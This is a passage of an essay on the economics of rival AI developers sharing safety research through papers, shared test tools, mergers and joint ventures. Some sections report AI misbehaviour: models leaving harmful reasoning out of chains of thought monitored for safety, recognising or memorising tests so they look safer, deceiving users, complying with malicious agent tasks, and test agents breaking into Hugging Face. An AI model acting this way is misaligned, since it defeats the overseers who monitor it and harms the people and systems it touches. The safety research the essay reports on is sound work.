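In the worked example, the owner loses 70 by disclosing a good technique and 10 by disclosing a poor one. If a developer gains 40 in these other ways from publishing a paper, whatever its quality, it will publish its poor techniques and keep its good ones private, so adverse selection returns even though nobody is paying. If three rivals would each have gained 100 from a good technique, they forgo 300 in total so that the owner can avoid losing 70. The owner's loss from disclosure would probably be larger in practice, because three readers erode a lead faster than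 one. Readers can partly correct this by testing published techniques and giving credit only for those that work, but the developer would still need to gain at least 70 from publishing a good technique.

A developer can also publish only part of a technique. Suppose it loses 20 by disclosing the general idea and another 50 by disclosing the detailed recipe, and gains 40 from the paper with or without the recipe. The developer does best to publish the idea and keep the recipe secret. Readers then get a real contribution, but not the most commercially useful part.

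Some research never starts because the developer that would do it earns nothing from its benefit to rivals, which economists call a spillover. If a technique would cost 150 to find and be worth 100 to each of four developers, together they would gain 250 after covering the cost. A developer that did the work alone and published it would recover only 100 from its own use. To break even, it would need at least another 50 from the publication, and more if publishing gave up some of its lead.

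### The chain-of-thought paper

In July 2025, researchers from several competing companies published a paper together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) asked developers to protect a useful property of current models, which is that their chains of thought can be monitored. Eleven of the 41 authors worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta and Amazon. The others came mostly from government, non-profit organisations and universities.

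Reasoning models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI system can read it and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave, which are sometimes as plain as "Let's hack".

The method has some basis in how the models work. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model produces each piece of text. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down and then reads it, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't need to, but training could change this.

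Korbak and colleagues list several ways that chains of thought could become harder to monitor. More reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer could make the text drift away from readable English. Training the text to look acceptable could make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning. Models with new architectures might reason in internal numbers and need no text. Even now, models can leave harmful reasoning out of the text, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

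"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers create standard measures of how well a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) can be monitored, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding what to train and release. The paper makes no recommendation on showing the chain of thought to users. Users could report problems they saw in it, but a developer might then train the text to look safe for legal and reputational reasons, which could make it useless for monitoring.

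Researchers from competing developers wrote the paper together without needing a new, jointly owned company. The valuation problem hardly arose, because each developer could check the argument against its own models' reasoning. Their employers lost little by disclosing the argument and research agenda. A developer could lose much more by acting on the paper, for instance if that meant giving up a faster architecture that reasoned without text. But the paper gives only its authors' individual views, so no company promised to give up such an architecture. The recommendations would also let a developer go ahead with one and explain its decision in the system card.

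*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, published in October 2025, includes a prompt that anyone can give to a capable language model to score reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). Publishing the measure as a prompt avoids one obstacle to testing a rival's technique. Apollo Research needed access to OpenAI's hidden reasoning for its study of scheming, but a developer can use this prompt to score its own model without showing anyone the reasoning, although outsiders then have to trust the score it reports.

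### Petri, a shared test tool

On 6 October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automates much of the work of testing a model for bad behaviour. As Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explains, a researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, such as one in which a hospital assistant discovers that its managers are monitoring it. A model called the auditor plays the people and simulates the software in that scenario, and it can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation. An experiment that Anthropic had once spent more than an afternoon building by hand took about 15 minutes with Petri.

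For the launch, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models from several companies. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 2,775 scores for each model tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic found concerning.

A company that publishes a test and then does well on it invites suspicion. Using other companies' models as judges helped but introduced other biases. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models milder scores than the other judges did, and Anthropic had tuned the judge's instructions for its own Claude Opus 4.1. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic said this would help people across the industry see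 the results as neutral, which suggests it had to give up some control over the test to make it a standard.

Anthropic had done the same with a commercial product. According to its *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, it gave its standard for connecting AI applications to other software to a fund it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The standard already had more than 10,000 active public servers. A company that sells AI applications gains directly when more software works with them, so this gift was easier to justify than giving away a safety test.

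Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a filter that rejects needlessly unrealistic moves by the auditor, but the first public version of Petri did not include it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a similar filter on 22 January, three and a half months after the launch, along with 70 new scenarios and more realistic versions of the old ones. On Claude models, the filter and the rewritten scenarios together cut the rate at which models said they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic has no firm evidence yet of how much they reduce recognition that models don't put into words. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models overlooked them.

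Anthropic said at launch that it was still experimenting with the filter, so the delay doesn't show that it was protecting a commercial secret. But during those months, outside users' tool was weaker than Anthropic's on the problem that makes safety techniques hardest to judge.

### What rivals have used

The clearest evidence of use by a competitor comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In its January results, Anthropic had singled out Grok 4 for its high rate of deceiving users. Eleven weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported an audit of the new model with an internal tool built on Petri 2.0. xAI wrote its own scenarios and published some unflattering results. When instructions from the business deploying the model encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 32% of the relevant tests, compared with 16% for Grok 4. It had improved on other measures; for example, it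 endorsed users' delusions in 2% of tests, down from 8% for Grok 4.1.

xAI also used Anthropic's published test for flattery and an OpenAI game in which one model tries to manipulate another into saying a codeword. To teach Grok when to refuse requests, it trained the model to reason about its refusal policy, "similar in spirit" to a method OpenAI had published in 2024. In certain domains, it drew on a second OpenAI paper, from 2025. Under licences, this would have meant negotiating with two competitors, and Musk had founded xAI to compete with one of them.

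The material xAI published in return was much less useful to others. xAI has not released its main refusal test (several thousand harmful requests in six languages), its collection of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), or its version of the audit tool. It also reports no measure of chain-of-thought monitorability in the system card, although an easy-to-run one had been public for six months. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report such measures once credible ones existed, and xAI may not think they do.

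One company's system card can't show how common such borrowing is. When Anthropic handed Petri over, it named one outside user, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. But developers don't have to list the tools they use, so others may have adopted Petri without saying so.

Developers have released safeguards as well as tests. In 2025 Meta published LlamaFirewall, an open-source system for protecting AI agents. Korbak and colleagues, one of whom helped create it, cite it as evidence that a monitor may catch more misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning than by watching its actions alone. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers that check content against a policy the user writes. A rival can download such a classifier and test it on its own traffic, instead of running the limited trials on a hosted copy that a licence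 would involve.

### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, in order to protect its lead. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals.

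Researchers said Google DeepMind had held back findings that Google's own models performed worse than others, as well as research on flaws in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Staff feared that publishing the OpenAI research would look like retaliation, according to ZDNet Korea's *"제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란*. The company replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers, and that it releases work on security flaws after giving the affected company time to act. Insiders told the Financial Times that papers on generative AI had become virtually impossible to publish. That seems too strong as a general description, since eleven Google DeepMind researchers signed the chain-of-thought paper three months later.

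Google DeepMind may have lost staff because of its publication rules. According to figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent, Google DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly twelve (Fortune, 2026). Of those who had left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers said the publication rules might have weakened one of Google DeepMind's main attractions.

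These figures fit the idea that publishing helps a developer recruit, but they can't show how much of the decline the rules caused. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported low morale and employee protests at the company, and some researchers have resigned over its military work. A competitor that pays more or has a better model to work on can also hire a disappointed researcher without publishing more.

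Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have relaxed the publication rules since. It changed a related restriction in autumn 2026, after British staff protested a contract clause that barred them for life from criticising Google. An executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and Google removed the lifelong part for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Existing contracts stayed the same. The change gives some former employees more freedom to discuss safety failures but doesn't allow them to publish confidential methods.

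### Commercial value, misuse risk and spoiled tests

Developers withhold safety research for commercial reasons, to prevent misuse, and to keep their tests reliable. The reason matters because payment or shared ownership can compensate a developer for losing its commercial lead, but won't make dangerous research safe to publish or a compromised test reliable again.

Unpublished research loses commercial value as competitors catch up. Chen and colleagues' agents took only hours to find good methods for well-measured faults, so a six-month embargo on such a method would protect very little. The same embargo on a recipe used to train the most capable models could cover a whole product generation.

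The risk of misuse depends on the asset. Publishing the details of a security flaw does much less harm once the affected company has fixed it, so it makes sense to wait until then. A working set of jailbreaks stays dangerous as long as some model is vulnerable to it. Open-weight classifiers also carry some risk, though a milder one, because an attacker can practise on a private copy until something gets through. A developer that uses one can add further checks and keep them secret.

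Published tests can lose their value because models learn from them. Korbak and colleagues note that memorisation sometimes distorts evaluation results. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *f* of situations, but has learned from published examples to behave well in a share *m* of those in the test. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then (1 − *m*)*f*. If *f* is 10% and *m* is one half, the result is 5%, the same as if a safety technique had halved the problem. An unpublished set of equally difficult situations would still give 10%, and comparing the two results would reveal *m*.

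Memorisation makes a model look more dangerous on tests of dangerous knowledge and safer on tests of deception. For example, a model trained on the answers to a public quiz on biological weapons scores higher than it otherwise would. Overestimating the danger hurts the developer, but it leads to more caution.

Publication weakens Petri less than it would a fixed list of questions, because Petri's auditor improvises a new conversation each time and users can write their own scenarios. But the conversations have a recognisable style. In Anthropic's analysis, the word "curious" appeared 233 times as often in the auditor's messages as in human chat. A model trained on web pages that contain Petri transcripts could learn to recognise that style, even in a scenario it had never seen. Developers can publish the tool and still keep some scenarios secret. Preferably, a neutral evaluator would hold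 these, since a company that held them could tune its own models to them.

### What a paper leaves out

Publication may be enough for most safety work. Chen and colleagues' agents relied heavily on published research, and xAI's system card shows a competitor adopting tests and training ideas without a contract. When a method is easy to test and the author gives up little by disclosing it, a jointly owned company would only add costs.

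Open publication is less useful for techniques that depend on know-how developers leave out of the paper. xAI's results show how hard it is to judge a method from outside. xAI trained Grok 4.20 along the lines OpenAI had described, and the model refused almost all harmful requests in conversation, but as an agent it complied with explicitly malicious tasks in 30% of tests. The published methods may work less well for agents, xAI may have applied them badly, or it may have aimed its training mainly at conversation. OpenAI's unpublished experience might help xAI find out which explanation is right.

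Few readers can check a technique that works only on the largest models. Universities can't afford to repeat the training, so the author's reputation depends on a few competitors that have little reason to announce that a rival's method worked. So authors may get too little credit for the best techniques, even though they give up the most by disclosing them.

Publication will probably remain the best way to share test tools, measures of monitorability and methods for addressing well-measured faults. Developers are much less likely to publish complete recipes for training the most capable models not to deceive, because the commercial value of those recipes exceeds what developers would gain from a paper.

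## Full merger or acquisition

A merger puts both companies' techniques under one owner, so neither research team has a commercial reason to hide its work from the other. In the worked example, a developer that shares a good technique loses 70 and its rival gains 100. An independent developer considers only its own loss, but an owner of both companies also counts the gain, so it shares the technique and comes out 30 ahead, or 10 ahead if the technique is poor. The merged company can also put the people who know the unwritten parts of a method on the same team as the people who need them, which a licence can't guarantee.

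In a full merger or acquisition, the two sides have to agree on a price before the buyer knows what the target's safety technique is worth. The buyer also takes on everything else the target owns.

### Pricing a whole company

Suppose the rest of the target's business is worth 1,000 to either owner. A buyer that can't tell a good technique from a poor one will pay at most 1,060 for the company. The owner of a good technique needs at least 1,070, so it refuses to sell, just as it would refuse to license the technique.

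The merger may still go ahead for unrelated reasons. If the combined company could save 10 on computing, the buyer could afford to pay 1,070. But if merging the two workforces cost 30, that would cancel the whole gain from sharing a good technique.

For real developers, the technique is a far smaller part of the acquisition price. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) put Anthropic's value at $800 billion in April 2026, level with OpenAI's. To get Anthropic's methods of training against deception, a rival would also have to buy its products, computing contracts and other research. A small error in valuing those other assets could easily exceed the value of the methods.

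Jean-François Hennart, a management scholar, built this difficulty into his theory of joint ventures. He argues that some joint ventures arise because two firms hold assets that they can't easily trade by contract, and buying the other firm outright would bring significant management costs. Researchers call this problem indigestibility, because the assets the buyer wants come mixed with others that it must absorb or get rid of.

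*Adverse Selection and the Choice between Joint Ventures and Acquisitions* (López-Duarte and García-Canal, 2002) summarises Hennart and Sabine Reddy's 1997 test of this idea on 175 Japanese investments in the United States. The Japanese firms preferred joint ventures to acquisitions when the American firm was large and had no separate divisions, which made it hard to buy only the part they wanted. A leading AI developer fits that description fairly well, since the same staff, computers and training runs often serve both safety and products.

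Another explanation for joint ventures is that buyers fear overpaying for a company they can't judge. *Asymmetric information and joint venture performance* (Reuer and Koza, 2000) tested this on 297 domestic and international joint ventures. It measured abnormal returns, the movement in the parents' share prices that the general market does not explain. Only joint ventures between parents from different industries, which presumably knew less about each other's assets, produced positive abnormal returns. A follow-up, *On lemons and indigestibility* (Reuer and Koza, 2000), argues that the difficulty of valuing assets before a deal and the cost of extracting and integrating them afterwards are complementary explanations, and that companies that are hard to value are often hard to absorb as well.

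The result is hard to apply to AI developers because industry is a poor measure of what they know about each other. Two developers can know each other's products well and still know little about each other's unpublished training methods, yet the result, taken literally, would predict no gain from a joint venture between them because they are in the same industry. The study also compared joint ventures with one another, not with mergers, and share prices on announcement reflect what investors expect rather than how the research turns out.

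### Shares, earn-outs and options

The buyer can reduce its risk by paying in shares. Suppose the buyer is also worth 1,000 and offers the target's owners 51% of the merged company instead of cash. If their technique is good, the merged company is worth 2,100 and their 51% is worth 1,071, just above the 1,070 they need. If it is poor, the merged company is worth 2,020 and their 51% is worth 1,030. The buyer keeps 49% of a company worth 2,060 on average, or about 1,009, so it gains too. The share offer works where the cash offer failed because the owners of a poor technique bear about half of the shortfall in value.

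But the target's owners now have to value the buyer's company. If that company is worth only 980, their 51% comes to 1,061 even with a good technique, and they should refuse. A 2% error is enough to spoil the deal, and few people would claim to value an AI developer that accurately. Economists have also proved that when both sides have private information, no bargaining procedure can in general secure every worthwhile sale without outside money.

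An earn-out makes part of the price depend on results after the sale. The buyer might pay 1,010 upfront and another 67 if the technique passes an audit. The best audit considered for licences passes 90% of good techniques and 20% of poor ones. With that audit, the owner of a good technique would expect to receive 1,070, and the buyer would pay 1,047 on average for a company worth 1,060 to it.

An audit of one company's safety technique is harder to arrange in a merger than in a licence. Once the merged company trains a model with both sides' techniques, it may be impossible to tell which one made the model more honest. Keeping the techniques separate until the audit would delay the benefit that justified the merger. The buyer also controls the staff and computing power that the technique needs, so it can make the technique more likely to fail the audit.

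López-Duarte and García-Canal describe another solution: the buyer takes a stake in the company with an option to buy the rest at the same price, and exercises the option only if the first valuation proves accurate. This works best when the buyer can learn the company's value without learning its secrets. A rival that sees enough of a training method to judge it may also be able to copy it. Copying would gain the rival 100, compared with 30 from buying the company for 1,070.

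### When the experts keep quiet

Before signing, a buyer normally inspects the target, which is called due diligence. Between rivals, this raises Arrow's paradox again, because a buyer that decides against the deal has still seen the technique. Inspection has limits even when the target cooperates. IESE Business School's *Choosing between acquisition or joint venture* (2013) notes that understanding a company may take first-hand experience, which comes only after the sale.

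The buyer also depends on its own researchers to interpret what they see. Fabrizi and Lippert (2011), in *Due diligence, research joint ventures, and incentives to innovate*, show why those researchers may hide what they learn. In their model, two companies each employ one researcher and choose between separate projects and a joint one. If the researchers put in efforts *e*₁ and *e*₂, the joint project succeeds with probability

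*e*₁ + *e*₂ − (1 − *s*)*e*₁*e*₂,

where *s*, between 0 and 1, is the degree of synergy. When *s* is 0, working together is no more likely to produce a success than working apart. During due diligence a researcher may discover *s*. He can't falsify the finding, but he can claim to have found nothing, and the owners can't be sure he is lying because sometimes it is true.

Joint research has two opposite effects on researchers' pay. If two separate projects both succeed, the companies split the market. Owners who work together take this into account and pay for less effort, so bonuses fall. But the owners of a joint project see only whether it succeeded, not who contributed, so rewarding effort is more expensive.

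The fall in bonuses matters more when the market is large, which gives researchers a reason to hide good news about the partnership. In one version of the model with a very large market, owners prefer joint work once *s* exceeds about 0.27, while researchers prefer it only above about 0.41. Between those values, a researcher who knows the partnership would be profitable keeps quiet. In smaller markets, researchers may want the partnership more than the owners do, so they hide bad news instead.

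Owners can pay researchers to disclose what they know. If the owners would otherwise keep the projects separate, they do best to cut the bonus for separate work when a researcher reports nothing and raise the bonus for joint work when he reports high synergy. If they would otherwise combine the projects, they raise the bonus for separate work and cut the bonus for a joint project that turns out to have low synergy after both researchers reported nothing. Sometimes disclosure costs more than the better decision is worth, so the owners don't pay for it.

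Fabrizi and Lippert argue that mergers create the same conflict, though they do not give the full derivation. The model fits AI developers only loosely. Many of their researchers own shares in their employer, which gives them a reason to report a profitable deal, and some would welcome a merger that made AI safer even if their pay fell. But the head of a safety team is often best able to judge a rival's methods, and may lose their job if those methods are better.

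### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter offers a way to combine efforts without agreeing on a price. It commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" another developer's value-aligned, safety-conscious project if that project comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with details left to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI first published the Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026).

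The assistance promised in OpenAI's Charter could mean anything from lending staff to a full merger. If OpenAI gave its techniques away, nobody would have to put a price on them first. But the Charter does not name anyone to decide whether a project is value-aligned or how close it is to AGI. If OpenAI decides, it will have strong commercial reasons to find a competitor's project unsuitable.

The promise has become weaker. The operating agreement of OpenAI's former commercial company put the Charter's principles ahead of profit, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that it keep the Charter. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to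 carry out its mission, and Delaware News (2025) lists a similar condition. But the new company's certificate of incorporation does not include the promise, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the promise is not legally binding without that.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the Charter's promise out of a new statement, *Our principles* (2026). He wrote instead that OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Charter was still online in August. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm the promise and explain how it would carry it out. Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called on developers to keep competing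 while they agree on common safety standards. None of these documents withdraws the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI would also have to approve any sale in writing, and it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

In November 2023, just after dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board reportedly asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. The board was looking for a new leader in a crisis, so the episode is poor evidence of how either company valued the other's safety research.

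### Start-ups and hired teams

Start-ups are much easier to buy. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose tools test AI applications for security flaws. A buyer can try such tools on its own systems before making an offer, and a small company has little else to absorb. But the acquisition gives a developer control of tests that other people use to check its products. Anthropic, by contrast, handed its testing tool Petri to a non-profit.

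A company can also hire a team and license its technology without buying the employer. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid to use its models. This kind of deal largely avoids indigestibility, because the buyer gets the people with the unwritten know-how without the rest of the company. The buyer still has to agree on the payment before it has worked with the team. A leading developer would have little reason to accept such an offer for its safety team, since it would have few people left who knew how to protect its models.

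### A weaker race and fewer checks

OpenAI made the promise in its Charter because it feared a race that left too little time for safety. A merger would remove one competitor from that race. OpenAI writes that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Two merged developers would know each other's standards. But the remaining companies would still be competing, and the merged company might move faster than either original company because it would have more computing power.

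A merger's effect on model safety depends partly on whether the merged company keeps both developers' safety techniques. Suppose each technique misses a certain dangerous fault one time in five, and the two fail independently. If the developers stay separate, the chance that at least one releases a model with the fault is 36%. A merged company that applied both techniques to a single model would miss the fault only 4% of the time. If it dropped one technique to save money, the figure would be 20%, and every customer would depend on the same technique. Over time, the merged company might also stop funding two separate research teams with different ideas about what could go wrong.

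Companies need outsiders to catch what they miss. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which Apollo Research and three other outside organisations assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. They could do the same at a merged company, but only with its permission. A competitor can test any model on sale, and it has a commercial reason to publish the faults it finds, as Anthropic did when it ran Petri on other companies' models.

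A merger between two of the largest developers would also concentrate power over AI, which Altman has promised in his principles to resist, and competition authorities could block it. If the merger went ahead and the techniques then proved disappointing, the companies would struggle to separate, because by then their researchers would know each other's secrets and their models would contain both sides' work.

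## How shared ownership deals with unknown value

A joint venture lets two developers combine a few techniques, keep everything else separate, and stop if the early results are disappointing. A merger allows none of this, and a one-off licence requires the buyer to agree to a price before trying the technique. Srinivasan Balakrishnan and Mitchell Koza built a theory of joint ventures on these differences.

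### Buying in pieces

In *Information asymmetry, adverse selection and joint-ventures*, Balakrishnan and Koza (1993) argue that joint ventures do better than markets and mergers when complementary assets are expensive to value. Partners can exchange assets piecemeal under shared ownership and control, so each sees how the other's assets perform before committing more of its own. López-Duarte and García-Canal add that a joint venture is easier to reverse than an acquisition, because the partners don't pay in full up front and can renegotiate or leave.

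In theory, companies have no reason to set up a joint venture when their assets are easy to value. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Silvia compared joint ventures with other contracts between companies that contribute complementary inputs. Without uncertainty or transaction costs, a lump-sum contract is always as efficient as a joint venture. Two developers with complementary techniques therefore have reason to form a jointly owned company only if they also face some other problem, such as not knowing what the techniques are worth.

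Balakrishnan and Koza tested their theory on 64 joint-venture announcements, using the abnormal returns on the parents' shares. López-Duarte and García-Canal count 65 and report that the study also covered 165 mergers and acquisitions, all announced between 1974 and 1977. Investors valued joint ventures more when the parents came from different industries, as Reuer and Koza later found too.

The theory can still apply to AI developers, since rivals in one industry may know little about each other's training methods. But it leaves out some problems that rivals have. In *The Effect of Inter-Partner Relatedness on Stock Market Reactions to Joint Venture*, Cernas Ortiz and Miles studied 214 ventures announced between 2000 and 2003 and found the highest returns when the partners' businesses were moderately related. They argue that close competitors race to learn from each other and spend heavily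 on controls to keep their partners from learning from them.

Among closely related partners, investors preferred marketing ventures to manufacturing ones. Cernas Ortiz and Miles suggest that a competitor can absorb manufacturing know-how more easily than it can imitate a brand. A method of training a model is much closer to manufacturing know-how than to a brand.

The wider evidence is mixed. Cernas Ortiz and Miles list three studies that favour closely related partners and six, including Balakrishnan and Koza's, that favour unrelated ones. One of the six is by Johnson and Houston, but according to Chang and Chen, a 1999 paper by the same two researchers found that ventures between companies in the same line of business create gains for both partners. Share prices can also rise because investors expect two rivals to compete less, whether or not pooling knowledge helps. So the theoretical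 case for a venture between direct rivals is reasonable, but this evidence doesn't show that such ventures succeed.

### Ten small exchanges

In the worked example, the owner of a good technique refuses a one-off swap because it would lose 70 and expects to receive only 60. It may agree if the exchange happens piece by piece.

Suppose the two developers divide each technique into ten equal parts and exchange one part at a time. Each part of a good technique is worth 10 to the recipient, and its owner loses 7 by disclosing it. For a poor technique, these figures are 2 and 1. After each exchange, both developers try the part they received, and the owner of a good technique stops if its partner's part is poor. Economists call this staged contribution, which means that partners hand over assets in parts and each step depends on the quality of what the other has delivered so far.

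With a good partner, the owner of a good technique gains 3 per exchange, or 30 in total. With a poor partner, it receives 2, gives up 7, and stops with a loss of 5. Its expected gain is

½ × 30 − ½ × 5 = 12.5,

so it now wants to take part. With *n* equal stages, the expected gain is 15 − 25/*n*.

| Number of stages | Loss against a poor partner | Expected gain for the owner of a good technique |
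|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −10 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 |

Two stages are enough to make the exchange worthwhile. With ten stages, the owner of a good technique would take part even if it thought the chance of meeting a good partner was only slightly above one in seven.

Averaged over all pairings, the ten-stage exchange gives the two developers a combined gain of 22. A one-off swap gives them 5, since only two owners of poor techniques would agree to it, and full knowledge would give them 40. The exchange falls short of 40 because it stops after one part when one technique is good and the other is poor. But by then each developer knows what the other has, at a tenth of the loss that full disclosure would cause. The owner of the poor technique could then buy the other nine parts of the good one. Those parts are worth 90 to the buyer, and the seller would lose 63 by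 disclosing them.

This assumes that testing is free. If testing each part costs a developer 1, the best number of stages is seven and the expected gain falls to about 7.4. If it costs more than 3.5, the exchange isn't worthwhile for the owner of a good technique, regardless of the number of stages. Because testing for rare harms is expensive, a real venture would probably have a few large stages instead of many small ones.

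Each part also has to be useful on its own. A recipe for training a model not to deceive may do nothing until it is complete, in which case the partner learns very little from the first nine parts. If the owner of a good technique needed six exchanges to recognise a poor partner, it would lose 30 each time it met one, and its expected gain would be zero.

Developers could begin with assets that a rival can check easily, such as test environments, and share training methods later. This limits early losses, but a company with excellent tests may still have poor training methods. The partners learn more from the early stages if they include a small piece of the kind of work they most want to share, such as a training method to reduce one narrow form of deception.

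### The last exchange

A developer shares the first nine parts partly because withholding one would end the exchange, but after the tenth part there is no further exchange to lose. If both developers hand over their last parts simultaneously, either one can withhold its own, save 7 and still receive its partner's. Both have this incentive, so neither delivers the tenth part.

If they expect this, the ninth exchange is effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies to it. Two perfectly calculating developers would work backwards to the first exchange and never start. Real companies might well start anyway, but they would become less generous as the end approached.

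The developers can avoid this by not fixing when the exchanges will end. Suppose they keep producing new parts of the same value, and after each exchange there is a probability *d* of another. A developer that always delivers gains 3 each time, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*) on average. One that withholds gains 10 once and nothing afterwards. Delivering is at least as good if *d* is 0.7 or more. A venture that does new research is easier to sustain than one that only exchanges existing techniques, because a partner that withholds always stands to lose future exchanges.

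They could also pay deposits, as Lewis and Schwartz propose. A deposit above 7 would stop a developer from openly refusing to deliver the tenth part, but the developer could still deliver a poor version of it.

### What ownership adds to a contract

The developers could agree to all ten exchanges by contract, without owning a company together. Lewis and Schwartz set out to show that such contracts can work, in response to research suggesting that companies with so much private information should merge. In their model, the partners first invest and report what they expect their products to be worth. They then report final values and decide which of them will use the factory. At each stage, either partner may quit after learning its own results.

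Even this arrangement relies on shared property, since the two companies acquire the factory jointly and a company that quits keeps a claim to part of its capacity. Lewis and Schwartz also warn that courts rarely enforce promises to invest or to report private information, and they recommend changes to the law.

Shared ownership can reduce the temptation to withhold the last part. Suppose the developers deliver their parts to a venture that charges each parent the full value of what it receives and divides the profit equally. A parent that delivers its tenth and last part gives up 7 and adds 10 to the venture's income, of which it gets back 5. Withholding the part now saves it 2 instead of 7. If combining the two techniques made the last part worth 14 to the partner, the parent's half share would cover the 7 it gives up.

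The parent's reward rises and falls with the quality of its contribution, without a court having to judge that quality. But the venture still has to find out what each part is worth to charge for it, which is as difficult as setting a royalty. A share in the venture also provides little incentive if the venture earns nothing. *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures* (Adams and Link, 2017) studied ventures supported by the US government's Advanced Technology Program and found that the projects' revenues were far below their costs. A safety venture would probably earn even less, unless its parents paid for regular testing or other companies bought its tools.

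Ownership is more useful for decisions that the contract didn't anticipate. Research may turn up an unexpected flaw in one parent's model, or a technique that works for a different purpose. The board of a jointly owned company can respond by changing the budget and reassigning staff, whereas parties to a contract would have to renegotiate. The company can also employ researchers from both parents in one place, where they see how a technique performs and learn the parts that nobody has written down.

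### Dividing a shared asset

Ownership also matters when the venture ends and the partners divide its property. Two theorems explain why an asset with two owners can be easier to allocate than an asset with one.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller of an object and a potential buyer. Each knows only their own valuation, the two valuations are independent, and either party can walk away. If the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no method of negotiation can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider contributes money. The seller has a reason to exaggerate the object's value and the buyer to understate it, so they sometimes fail to agree.

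For example, a computing cluster could be worth anything from nothing to $100 million to each company, with all values equally likely. Under one procedure, both companies name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. If both bargained as well as possible under this rule, a seller that valued the cluster at $60 million would ask for $65 million, and a buyer that valued it at $80 million would offer about $62 million. They would not trade, and would miss a gain of $20 million.

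Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure does better on average in this case, although a sale happens only when the valuations differ by at least $25 million. As a result, 44% of the worthwhile sales do not happen, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get 84% of the possible gains. To complete every worthwhile sale, an outsider would have to provide about $16.7 million.

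The theorem doesn't directly apply to the two-quality example used here, because a fixed price can sometimes achieve efficient trade when there are only a few possible valuations. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) showed that efficient trade is also sometimes possible when an extra dollar matters less to a richer trader. The theorem assumes that it matters equally however rich the trader is, which is probably closer to the truth for large companies than for individuals.

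Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, studied what happens if the parties own the object together. A partner with half the shares has less incentive to lie about the object's value because it doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling. If it exaggerates the value, it may have to buy at an inflated price, and if it understates it, it may have to sell for too little.

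For two partners with shares *r*₁ and *r*₂ and valuations drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, their condition for an efficient division becomes

*r*₁² + *r*₂² ≤ 2/3.

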